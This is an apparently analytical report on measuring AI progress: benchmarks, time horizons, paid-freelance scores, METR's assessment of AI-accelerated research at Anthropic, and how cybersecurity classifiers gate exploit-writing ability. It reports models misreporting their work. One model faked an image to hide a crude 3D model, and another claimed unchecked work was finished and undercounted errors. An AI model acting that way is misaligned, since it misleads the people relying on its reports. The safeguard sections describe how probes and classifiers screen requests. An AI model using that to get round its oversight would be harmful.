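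For a harder test, AISI uses cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks. The model starts with access to the network and must carry out a whole attack, which takes 32 steps in the range called The Last Ones. A later version of Mythos Preview completed that range in six of ten attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in three of ten. No model, including the earlier version of Mythos Preview, had completed Cooling Tower before. The developer had improved the model between AISI's two rounds of testing without releasing a new one, so release dates can miss some of the progress. Neither range has active defenders, so the results don't show how the model would do against a company that was watching for intruders.

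A separate study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, used METR's method with ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the length of security tasks that AI can complete has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. With two million tokens, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex succeeded half the time on tasks that take experts about three hours. METR's figure for Opus 4.6 on METR's own tasks is four times longer.

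These studies agree more closely on how fast time horizons are growing than on how long they are. AISI also analyzed METR's software data at 80% success and found a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024, close to its own estimate of 4.7 months. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but very different horizons. A horizon of "three hours" or "twelve hours" therefore means little without the type of task, the success rate and the token limit.

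### Paid freelance work

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on work that clients paid for. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index, a project of the research nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025). It contains 240 projects from 358 verified freelancers on Upwork, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). The projects cover 23 fields, including architecture, animation, audio production and web apps, and are together worth more than $144,000. Half took the professional at least 11.5 hours, and the average was 28.9 hours.

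An agent gets the client's brief and files and has to produce everything the client ordered. In one project, it receives only a recorded voiceover and has to make a 60-second animated advertisement for a tree-care company. Human evaluators compare the result with what the professional delivered and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work at least as good as the professional's, with no partial credit for almost finished projects.

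| Result published | Model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| Mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | About 21% each | About 50 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

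The project counts are calculated from the percentages. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives the November results, with Fable 5.2 run at a high effort setting. Fable 5's score was first reported as 16.1%, based on only 218 projects because a US government order interrupted its evaluation. Even if it had failed the other 22, it would have scored 14.6%.

The rise from 6 projects to 99 is too large to be explained by chance. With 240 projects, the sampling error on 41.3% is about six percentage points either way. Changes in the test setup do account for some of the rise. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, evaluators gave the mid-2026 models a desktop with over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that critiques the work until it finds no more problems or the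 budget runs out. The critic helps because the worker agents tend to overrate their own output.

The jump from 4.2% to 15.8% therefore reflects better tools as well as a better model. Comparing Opus 4.8 with Fable 5 is fairer because both used the new setup, and Fable 5 still scored almost twice as high. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project and Opus 4.8 had $50, but the evaluators set the higher limit because Fable 5 costs more per token and they wanted most projects to finish within it.

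Human grading is slow and expensive, so the Center tried replacing it with an AI judge. It tuned the judge to match human decisions on older models, then applied it to two new ones. The judge accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while human graders accepted 6.3% and 8.3%. It ranked the models almost correctly but would have made progress look much faster than it was. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, while its 3D model was a crude, untextured shape. Catching this requires opening the 3D file and looking around, which AI agents still do badly.

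Even work from the stronger models often falls short in ways that are easy to miss at a quick look. Fable 5 redesigned an engagement ring far better than earlier models had, but the prongs holding the stone were too crude for a jeweler. The Center showed three of its projects as examples and said no client would accept any of them as finished.

The index also shows that time horizons don't work for every kind of task. Models do not fail more often on projects that took the professionals longer; if anything, they do slightly better on them. A trained musician can transcribe music quickly, but the models still can't, even though they can finish some digital art or coding in minutes that would take a person hours. The time a task takes people is a decent guide to its difficulty in software but not across freelance work in general, so the 41.3% can't be converted into a number of hours.

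### Easy questions, asked more than once

All of these measures are based on success at hard or long tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), by Kelly and colleagues at Google, instead uses 544 questions that are easy for people. The researchers built the exam from questions that at least one model had already answered wrongly, then tested 18 models on it.

On a single try, the five best models got 96% to 98% of the exam's questions right, so by ordinary scoring the exam was nearly saturated in the month it came out. When a model had to answer correctly across repeated tries and close variants of the same question, their average fell to 86%, meaning they still failed about one easy question in seven.

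Occasional errors can explain a drop of that size. If a model answers correctly 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get five tries in a row right only about 86% of the time. A company that sends the model thousands of similar requests would notice errors regularly, even though a person checking one answer rarely would.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting models reason for longer helped far less with visual perception than with text. This fits the freelance results, since much of that work is visual. It also suggests that using more compute won't fix most of these errors. Kelly and colleagues conclude that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance and hide its worst.

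The time horizon has the same limitation, since it usually marks the task length at which a model fails half the time. METR does not publish a horizon at 99% success, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few faulty ones could ruin the estimate. The formula gives a rough figure. With a slope of 1, the 99% horizon is 1/99 of the 50% horizon, so a model with a 40-hour horizon would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about 24 minutes. METR expects horizons at high reliability to grow at a similar rate, which would eventually make models dependable on long tasks, but this is a guess because nobody has measured it.

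### Do the tests overstate progress or hide it?

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says people usually take the time-horizon chart to mean that models are improving so fast that they may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. That conclusion assumes that progress on tidy software tasks carries over to ordinary work, and there is good reason to doubt that it fully does. Much of the recent improvement comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. This works best when a program can check the answer, as Newsroom America notes, and METR's original tasks were all of that kind. A model could therefore improve faster on such tasks than on the rest of a programmer's job.

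Outside software, the time horizon greatly overstates what a model can do. Astra's 50% time horizon is about 40 hours. If freelance projects behaved like METR's tasks, Astra would complete roughly three-quarters of projects that take a person 11.5 hours, the median length in the Remote Labor Index. (This assumes its 80% horizon is one-fifth as long as its 50% horizon, in line with earlier models METR tested.) Its actual score on the index was about 21%.

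Whether it also overstates the pace is less clear. Naam points out that OpenAI's measured horizon on its own internal work, at 80% success, grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. This is the most serious evidence for slower progress because it measures growth on real work, but it covers only four months at one company. Employees also tend to give models harder jobs as the models improve, which could hold the measured horizon down, and I know of no figures that would separate this effect from slower progress.

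The Remote Labor Index consists of messy projects graded by people, and the best score still rose 16-fold in about a year. That rise would be hard to explain if gains on benchmarks did not carry over to useful work. It looks especially steep, though, because the score started near zero, where a few more successes can double it.

Saturation hides progress on tasks with clear instructions and a result that a program can check, so the published numbers for these tasks probably understate the newest models. METR could not find an upper limit for Mythos 5, and AISI has to restrict the models it tests to get a measurement. Saturation can't explain low scores on tasks that call for judgment, because those tests still leave plenty of room for higher scores. In METR's November tests, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The evaluation-design task produced nothing useful,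 but METR's ratings rose from "clearly below the bar" for the models of a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5. These grades are too coarse to give a doubling time, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

For now, the Remote Labor Index is the best guide to progress on useful work, because humans grade the work and the best score is far from both 0% and 100%. It may not stay useful for long, since one more doubling would take the best score to 83%.

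## Is progress speeding up because AI helps with the research?

Anthropic's models probably started improving faster in late 2025, and AI help with the research is probably a large part of the reason. METR spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and estimated in November 2026 that the pace of improvement had roughly doubled. In June, Anthropic had found no sign of a lasting speed-up in its own figures. Outsiders can check only part of METR's evidence, and other explanations fit that part about as well.

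### A jump or compounding

A model may land above the trend line because its developer made one unusual advance, after which progress continues at the old rate from a higher level. It may also land there because progress is compounding, with each model speeding up work on the next.

Suppose a company's models used to gain 4 points on an index with each release, and then one gains 8. These invented numbers show three ways the series could continue:

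| | Old trend | Jump | Steady doubling | Compounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Model 1 | 104 | 108 | 108 | 108 |
| Model 2 | 108 | 112 | 116 | 120 |
| Model 3 | 112 | 116 | 124 | 138 |
| Model 4 | 116 | 120 | 132 | 165 |

Model 1 scores 108 in every case, so a single model above trend can't show which is happening. After a jump, the scores stay 4 points above the old trend. With a steady doubling, where the pace doubles once and stays there, the gap grows by 4 points with each model. That pattern could happen if AI help raised the pace once and then stopped adding to it. Under compounding, where each gain is one and a half times the last, the gap grows from 4 points to 12, 26 and 49.

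### Two models, nine weeks apart

By June 2026 two Anthropic models had scored above the company's old trend line on the AECI, its version of Epoch's index. Mythos Preview scored 158.91 (95% interval 156.19 to 162.84) and Mythos 5 scored 161.29 (157.32 to 165.39). According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the two scores were above the line by a similar amount. If the speedup from AI's help with research were compounding, Mythos 5 should have been further above the line than Mythos Preview, so Anthropic concluded that the earlier model was a jump and that progress had since continued at the old rate.

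The scores only weakly support that conclusion. If both models were equally far above the line, the line rose by about 2.4 points in the nine weeks between their launches. At twice that pace, Mythos 5 would have scored about 163.7, which is still inside its interval. Anthropic calculated the intervals by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, so a different choice of tests could have hidden a doubling of the pace or made one appear.

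Anthropic also measured internally how much AI was speeding up its work, combining productivity estimates with data on usage and output. It kept most of the details private for competitive reasons. It judged that AI helped substantially with specific, well-defined tasks, but that the overall speedup was "well short" of a sustained doubling. AI helped mostly with carrying out engineering work, and much less with deciding what to research.

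Staff experience supported the same conclusion. In a sample of 886 everyday uses of Mythos 5, Anthropic found 41 cases in which the model stated an unverified guess as fact and 16 in which it reported work as finished or checked when it wasn't. While monitoring one software release, the model declared the release healthy after checking for only one type of error, and later undercounted the errors by a factor of 20. These mistakes are good reasons to think the model couldn't replace a senior engineer, but they are weaker evidence about how much it speeds up work, since a team that catches them could still work much faster with the model than without it.

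The company's automated research tests no longer helped to settle the question, because Mythos 5 beat the top human threshold on all but one of them. In one test, models have to speed up the training of a small language model. Mythos 5 sped it up about 70-fold on average, compared with about 4-fold for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025.

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic's statement that the gains it could identify behind the jump came from human research. Anthropic had interviewed the people involved to confirm that the AI models of the time gave them no significant help. The article suggests that a one-off increase in training compute (the computing power used to train a model) also contributed. Neither cause would make the next model arrive sooner.

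### The August risk report

Anthropic's safety rules, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), set a threshold for automated research that the company can reach in two ways. Its models could become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Or Anthropic could "observe or expect" progress at twice the normal rate, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase. The normal rate is the fastest progress Anthropic sustained over at least three model generations without significant AI help.

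Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. In the policy's example, a company's training compute and algorithms each improve threefold a year, for a combined ninefold gain. At double that rate, the yearly gain would be 81-fold (9 × 9).

In mid-August, Anthropic said in a risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, though not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). By then, Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code going into the company's production systems. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary, notes that the company still rated the risk from automated research as "low" but was less confident in that rating than before, because its best tests could no longer measure further gains.

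METR also read the private version, which was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just under 2. The company thought that figure was more likely too high than too low, but said it was plausible that the true speed-up exceeded 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told the public more than "less than two".

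This criticism seems fair, because the difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in such estimates, yet the public wording made the company look safely below its threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But it also said it was plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

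### METR's November assessment

METR had much better access for its own study. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, mostly for analyzing the data.

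METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR called this estimate highly uncertain and said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times.

AECI scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

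METR reached a different answer from Anthropic's in June largely because it had data on more models. Mowshowitz points out that the public models alone are consistent with progress having jumped at Mythos Preview and then returned to its old rate. The newer internal models rule that out, since they are increasingly far from the old trend line. Anthropic's published estimates had also been rising, from at least 1.5 in the safety document for Claude Opus 5.5 to about 1.7 in one for a Haiku model.

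In the table's terms, this is evidence against a jump, but it doesn't show compounding. Steady doubling would also make the estimates rise for a while, because each new model adds a point to the steeper part of the line.

The speed-up is less clear outside Anthropic. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Time horizons don't show a doubled pace either. By Ho and colleagues' conversion, an index that rises twice as fast should halve the horizon's doubling time. The latest reported doubling time, about 110 days, is no shorter than the 89 days for models released since 2024. But these doubling times cover public models from several companies, so they could easily miss a change inside one company.

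### How much of it is due to AI?

METR guessed that AI help accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up but stressed how uncertain this was. It thought other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the pace first picked up. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. But EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence that AI is the cause.

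Part of the reason is that Anthropic redacted what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and said its aim was to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had happened and whether its findings depended on them, but it couldn't describe some of them clearly without revealing what it had agreed to keep secret.

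METR says much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to put it together. So the 80% is best treated as the opinion of well-informed outsiders. Taken literally, it would mean AI help alone had raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate, since 80% of an extra 0.9 is 0.72.

### A threshold met on expectations

In early November, Anthropic said in its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. In an amended version on November 10, it said it had met the threshold. It based this on the future models it expected and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

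The policy allows for this, because an expected doubling counts as much as an observed one. The announcement therefore doesn't confirm METR's estimate, since a company that had measured a speed-up of 1.7 and expected its next model to raise that above 2 could have made the same statement. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material, went further than Anthropic and argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the company had already crossed the threshold.

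### What a doubling would require of researchers

If AI help has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as fast. Cotra reaches this conclusion in three steps, and the numbers from Anthropic's policy make the first step easier to follow.

Progress comes from training compute and better algorithms. In the policy's example, each contributes a factor of 3 a year. To reach 81-fold growth while compute still grows threefold, algorithms must contribute a factor of 27, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 times the normal speed for this step, but widens the range to 2 to 3 times because it is uncertain how much of the speed-up comes from AI.

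Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple model in which labor and experiment compute matter equally:

algorithmic progress = √(labor × experiment compute)

Tripling progress with the same compute then takes nine times the labor, because √9 = 3. Doubling it takes four times the labor.

Finally, good ideas get harder to find, and they run out sooner when researchers work faster. Cotra thinks that after several months at the higher pace, the AI help needed to sustain it might be equivalent to making every researcher work about ten times faster. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a roughly twelvefold speed-up.

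That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up. When Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain from Mythos Preview in the spring, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked for basic details, such as what question staff had been asked and how long they spent answering it. In May, METR (2026) found that the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing response as a "no".

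Counts of code are also hard to interpret. Suppose a researcher spends half the day coding, and every project needs a fixed amount of other work. Even instant coding could then only double the number of projects. If the amount of code goes up much more than that, either the other work has become faster too or much of the extra code is worth less. Kwa uses this kind of reasoning to estimate research speed from Anthropic's code output, though others at METR dispute the analysis. One reply illustrates the second possibility with a team that can now test more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

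Cotra's last step also matters for whether progress will compound. If ideas keep getting harder to find, a fixed amount of AI help raises the pace only for a while before progress drifts back toward its old rate. Even a steady doubling would require the help to keep growing. Cotra thinks it will, and that simply extrapolating the trend implies superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) within a year. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted its analysis of the bottlenecks.

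### Could reinforcement learning explain it instead?

The most serious rival explanation is that Anthropic learned to use reinforcement learning at scale, as OpenAI did earlier. After METR's assessment came out, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist made this case in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that began in 2024.

On Epoch's public index, OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Coding agents weren't yet good enough to have caused this. Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024, but their pace also roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company seems to have sped up only once. If coding agents had added a second doubling, the frontier would be moving four times as fast as it once did, and it isn't.

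A change of leader can also make the whole industry appear to accelerate. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* describes the same effect in revenue. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold, so the growth rate of their combined revenue rose as Anthropic's share of it increased, even with no change in either company's rate.

A speed-up from reinforcement learning may not last, because part of it comes from increases in compute that can't continue at the same rate. If a developer uses 1 unit of compute on reinforcement learning and 100 on the rest of a model's training, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from 101 to 110, or about 9%. A second tenfold increase raises the total to 200, and a third raises it to 1,100. After that, compute for reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as total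 training compute. Progress should then slow, unless better methods make up the difference.

METR's finding on training compute counts against the simplest form of this explanation. METR saw Anthropic's data on reinforcement learning and on training compute in each area, so it was well placed to notice an unusual rise in spending. But a company can also get more out of reinforcement learning by designing better practice tasks, which may not show up in the compute figures. METR accepts that factors other than AI were important in late 2025. The disagreement is over what has kept the pace high since then, and Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI.

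This explanation also has a problem, because OpenAI's faster pace held roughly steady after 2024. If reinforcement learning caused it, the effect lasted longer than one would expect from a brief burst of spending.

### More compute for experiments

Compute for experiments may also explain some of the speed-up, and METR's statement about training compute may not cover it. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that if AI made researchers faster, Anthropic had a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute to test their ideas. Counting that compute separately brings AI's share of the speed-up below 50%.

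The argument uses a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which software progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. If labor and compute grow by the same factor, labor contributes 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. Multiplying that 55% by METR's 80% gives a rough estimate of 44% for AI's share.

Whether the extra compute counts against AI as the cause depends partly on how credit is assigned, since Anthropic may have bought it only because AI gave its researchers more ideas to test. The distinction matters for forecasts because software can spread through a company in days, while chips and data centers take much longer to add. If faster research depends on ever more compute for experiments, it will compound more slowly than in Cotra's extrapolation.

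### What would separate the causes

OpenAI is the most useful comparison because it had its reinforcement-learning speed-up in 2024 and its researchers now have strong coding agents too. If AI help sped up Anthropic, OpenAI's models should accelerate a second time, but if Anthropic was only catching up on reinforcement learning, OpenAI should continue at roughly its pace since 2024. A proper test would need to include OpenAI's internal models, since Anthropic's change of pace didn't show up in its public models alone.

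METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, where reinforcement learning helps most, so we would expect its result under either explanation. Faster research should eventually improve models on open-ended work as well. The Remote Labor Index scores from November are encouraging on this point, but the index has no scores from before October 2025 to compare them with.

Anthropic could also run an experiment in which it randomly assigns some research projects to use last year's models for a month, gives every project the same compute, and compares the results. This would measure how much AI helps more directly than surveys or lines of code do, although a month is too short to show whether the research leads to better models. It would also slow down part of the company's research, which may be why no such result has appeared.

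Distinguishing a steady doubling from compounding mainly requires data from more models. AECI scores have intervals of about four points either way, so two or three more releases may not be enough unless the gains grow quickly.

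## How much more can the same model do without its safeguards?

How much more the model can do without its safeguards depends heavily on the task. With its safeguards off, the model behind Claude Fable 5 turned browser crashes into working exploits in 88% of attempts. The weaker model that takes over when the safeguards are on did so in 9%. The two models scored within six percentage points of each other when they only had to reproduce a flaw that someone had already described. In most other work the public version performs almost as well as the model without safeguards, but the size of the gap in biology is uncertain.

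### What happens to a flagged request

Anthropic screens for dangerous cybersecurity requests in two stages. First, a detector called a probe checks all traffic by analyzing the numbers the model computes internally while it works on an answer. If the probe detects something suspicious, a second classifier, itself a language model, checks the conversation. The system combines both results to decide whether to block.

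Running a careful check on everything would be slow and take a lot of compute, while a lighter check would raise too many false alarms to act on alone. Anthropic trained the second classifier on harmful conversations, then added attacks its automated testers had generated. It gave extra weight to long tasks the model does by itself, because those make large-scale abuse possible.

In Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8 then took over automatically. Other companies' software reaches the model through an interface called the API, where the default is a refusal with a stated reason unless developers turn on fallback.

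Safeguard settings matter when comparing test scores, because the same model can get three different results on the same hacking test. It scores high with the safeguards off, about as well as Opus 4.8 with fallback on, and close to zero if a flag ends the attempt. Anthropic used the last setting for a chart in its launch announcement, in which Fable 5 made no progress on the hacking tasks.

Fallback was rare in everyday use, but the classifiers can also lower scores on tests that have little to do with hacking. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, points to a footnote in Anthropic's results for the September models. Fable 5.1 scored 5.1 points below Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, because of the cybersecurity safeguards. Paddo says that the tasks involved no hacking and that the safeguards therefore lowered the score without making anyone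 safer.

### Four security tests

In the June system card, Anthropic gave security scores for Mythos 5 but none for Fable 5. Anthropic's classifiers had triggered consistently on every security test the company tried, so it treated Fable 5 as equal to Opus 4.8. On ExploitBench, for example, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts. The difference between Mythos 5's scores and Opus 4.8's therefore shows how much more the model can do without its safeguards, as long as nobody gets around the classifiers.

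The flags on ExploitBench came after 27 turns on average, where a turn is one step of acting and seeing the result. Attempts could last up to 300 turns, so Fable 5 did the first part of the job with its full capabilities. It probably achieved little in those early turns, since it made no progress when flags ended its attempts.

The four tests cover different parts of an attacker's work:

- CyberGym contains 1,507 flaws that people had already found in open-source software. The model gets a general description of each flaw and has one try at triggering it.
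- OSS-Fuzz, which Anthropic developed, gives the model about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects and no hints. It has to find a flaw and take it as far as it can. The score in the table is the share of cases in which it could at least overwrite part of the program's memory, the level above which Anthropic sees more serious risk.
- ExploitBench uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. The model gets the flawed version and the patch that fixes it, and has to build an attack. The test counts how many of 16 steps it completes, from reaching the flaw to running any code it likes.
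- The Firefox test starts from crashes that an earlier Claude model found in version 147 of the browser. The model has to turn one into an exploit that copies a secret. The test leaves out some of the browser's protections, so success here would not be enough to attack a real user.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 4.8 | Gap in percentage points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 83.8% | 78.1% | 5.7 | 0.4 |
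| OSS-Fuzz | 32.4% | 18.2% | 14.2 | 0.8 |
| ExploitBench | 78% | 40% | 38 | 1.7 |
| Firefox | 88.4% | 8.8% | 79.6 | 4.4 |

The last column is calculated from the scores. It is only a rough guide for ExploitBench, because those scores are the average share of steps completed rather than success rates.

The gap grows as the work moves from finding a flaw to exploiting it, including within OSS-Fuzz. Mythos 5 caused at least a crash in 80.0% of cases, 1.3 times as often as Opus 4.8 at 61.5%. It overwrote memory 1.8 times as often as Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 took full control of the program in 13 cases, and Opus 4.8 never did.

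In an earlier Anthropic analysis of ExploitBench, every model tested could trigger the flaws. Only models from Claude Opus 4.6 onward made any progress inside V8's sandbox, a sealed-off area that limits the damage a flaw can do. Mythos Preview did distinctly better than the other models at the next big hurdle, escaping from the sandbox.

Claude Opus 5, released after Opus 4.8, fits the same pattern. It was better than Opus 4.8 at finding flaws, even though Anthropic did not train it specifically for security work. It remained far behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them. Models seem to get better at finding flaws as they improve generally, so a fallback model can come close to Mythos at this and still be much less useful to an attacker.

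### The same two models, far apart or close together

Percentages can mislead near the top and bottom of the scale. Going from 50% to 55% removes a tenth of a model's failures, while going from 90% to 95% removes half. Log-odds correct for this:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the success rate and ln is the natural logarithm. A rate of 50% gives 0, and rates close to 0% or 100% give values far from 0, in opposite directions.

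On the Firefox test, the log-odds of success were ln(0.884 / 0.116) = 2.03 for Mythos 5 and ln(0.088 / 0.912) = −2.34 for Opus 4.8, a gap of about 4.4. On CyberGym they were 1.64 and 1.27, a gap of about 0.4. Mythos 5's odds of success were therefore about 79 times Opus 4.8's on Firefox, but only 1.5 times on CyberGym.

The gap between the two models is 14 times as large on Firefox as on CyberGym in percentage points, and about 12 times as large in log-odds. Correcting for the shape of the percentage scale therefore changes little, so high scores alone can't explain why the models look so close on CyberGym.

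In the capability index's formula, a model's score on a benchmark, in log-odds, is α × (C − D), where α is the benchmark's slope, C is the model's ability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. Subtracting one model's log-odds from the other's cancels out the difficulty and leaves α times the difference in ability. If a single number described how good each model is at security work, the Firefox test would need a slope about 12 times as steep as CyberGym's.

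Some of that is plausible because of how Anthropic designed the Firefox test. It ran 250 attempts, five for each of 50 kinds of crash, but in each attempt the model could look through the available crashes and pick the most promising one. A model that can exploit one good crash may therefore succeed almost every time, while a model that can't exploit any will fail almost every time. The 250 attempts amount to far fewer than 250 independent tests, and the 4.4 figure probably exaggerates the difference in skill.

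The other explanation is that finding and exploiting flaws are partly separate skills, and Mythos 5's lead is mostly in exploiting them. Results for two other models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, support this. The security firm XBOW tested how well models detect vulnerabilities. According to its chart, reproduced by The Decoder, Mythos Preview found about 11 flaws for each one it missed, and GPT-5.5 found about 7.5. That is a gap of 0.4 in log-odds, the same as on CyberGym. On ExploitBench, the two models scored 69% and 34%, a gap of about 1.5 in log-odds.

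A real difference between two models can be hard to see when both score near 100%. Mythos 5 caused some kind of crash in 99.4% of CyberGym tasks and Opus 4.8 in 95.7%, which is about 9 failures against 65 and a gap of 2.0 in log-odds. That figure is fragile, since nine more failures by Mythos 5 would reduce it to 1.3. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Ho, 2026) found the same problem in the public evidence on Mythos Preview, whose large lead was clear on ExploitBench and a similar test called ExploitGym but not on tests that were close to saturation.

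The exploitation tests matter more for judging what a misuser would gain. Someone who already has Opus 4.8 gains little from a model that is slightly better at triggering described flaws, but much more from one that can turn a crash into a working attack.

### Whole attacks

In a real intrusion, an attacker has to explore the network and move from machine to machine, as well as use exploits. Mythos Preview completed both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks, which test all of these steps. Mythos 5 is at least comparable to Mythos Preview, so the model underlying Fable 5 could probably do about as well without its safeguards. Anthropic designed its classifiers to cover network exploration and movement between machines as well as exploits.

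These results can't settle whether Anthropic's own risk rating is right, though they might seem to conflict with it. The company uses two tiers for hacking ability and put Mythos 5 in the lower one, for models that still depend on people to complete large operations. Models in the higher tier can run operations entirely by themselves, develop new methods of attack and adapt to keep their access. The simulations have no active defenders, so they don't test whether a model can keep its access once someone notices it. The institute is building harder versions with active defenses, according to The Decoder.

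### The security gap after June

The gap between the public and restricted versions has narrowed in some areas and widened in others since June. The two versions should now be much closer at finding flaws in source code, because Anthropic has allowed the public version to do this since Fable 5.1.

When Fable 5.2 blocks a security request, such as one to write an exploit, it still falls back to Opus 4.8, although Anthropic has since released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). The safeguard gap for exploit writing has therefore probably widened since June, because Mythos has been upgraded twice while the fallback model has stayed the same.

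The main new score comes from CVE Rediscovery, which tests how many of 1,829 already published vulnerabilities a model can find. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, and Opus 5.5 with its safeguards disabled found 81.3%, a difference of 0.7 in log-odds. This difference does not measure how much more the same model can do without its safeguards, because Opus 5.5 is not the model that Fable falls back to, and the models have always been close on this kind of task.

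Reports from users suggest that Mythos 5.2 is a larger step than this score implies. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said it roughly doubled Mythos 5.1's vulnerability discovery metrics in scans of Firefox. Anthropic also says an unnamed security firm found that every other frontier model it had tried missed one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found. Anthropic, which sells the model, released both statements, but Mozilla's is stronger evidence because it comes from a named engineer comparing two versions on the same software.

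Ordinary users are more likely to notice the drop in false alarms. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, with security blocks down by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. If those were the only two kinds of block, about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks concerned security. Anthropic says the new safeguards are as robust as the old ones. If so, Fable 5.2 should score closer to Mythos 5.2 on everyday programming tests without giving attackers any more help than before.

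### Biology

Fable 5 launched with two layers of protection in biology. Like other recent Claude models, it had classifiers that block a narrow set of requests about weapons. Anthropic added a broad block on biology and chemistry because it no longer trusted the narrow classifiers to be enough. Models had become more useful for laboratory science, and well-funded groups might try to exploit that.

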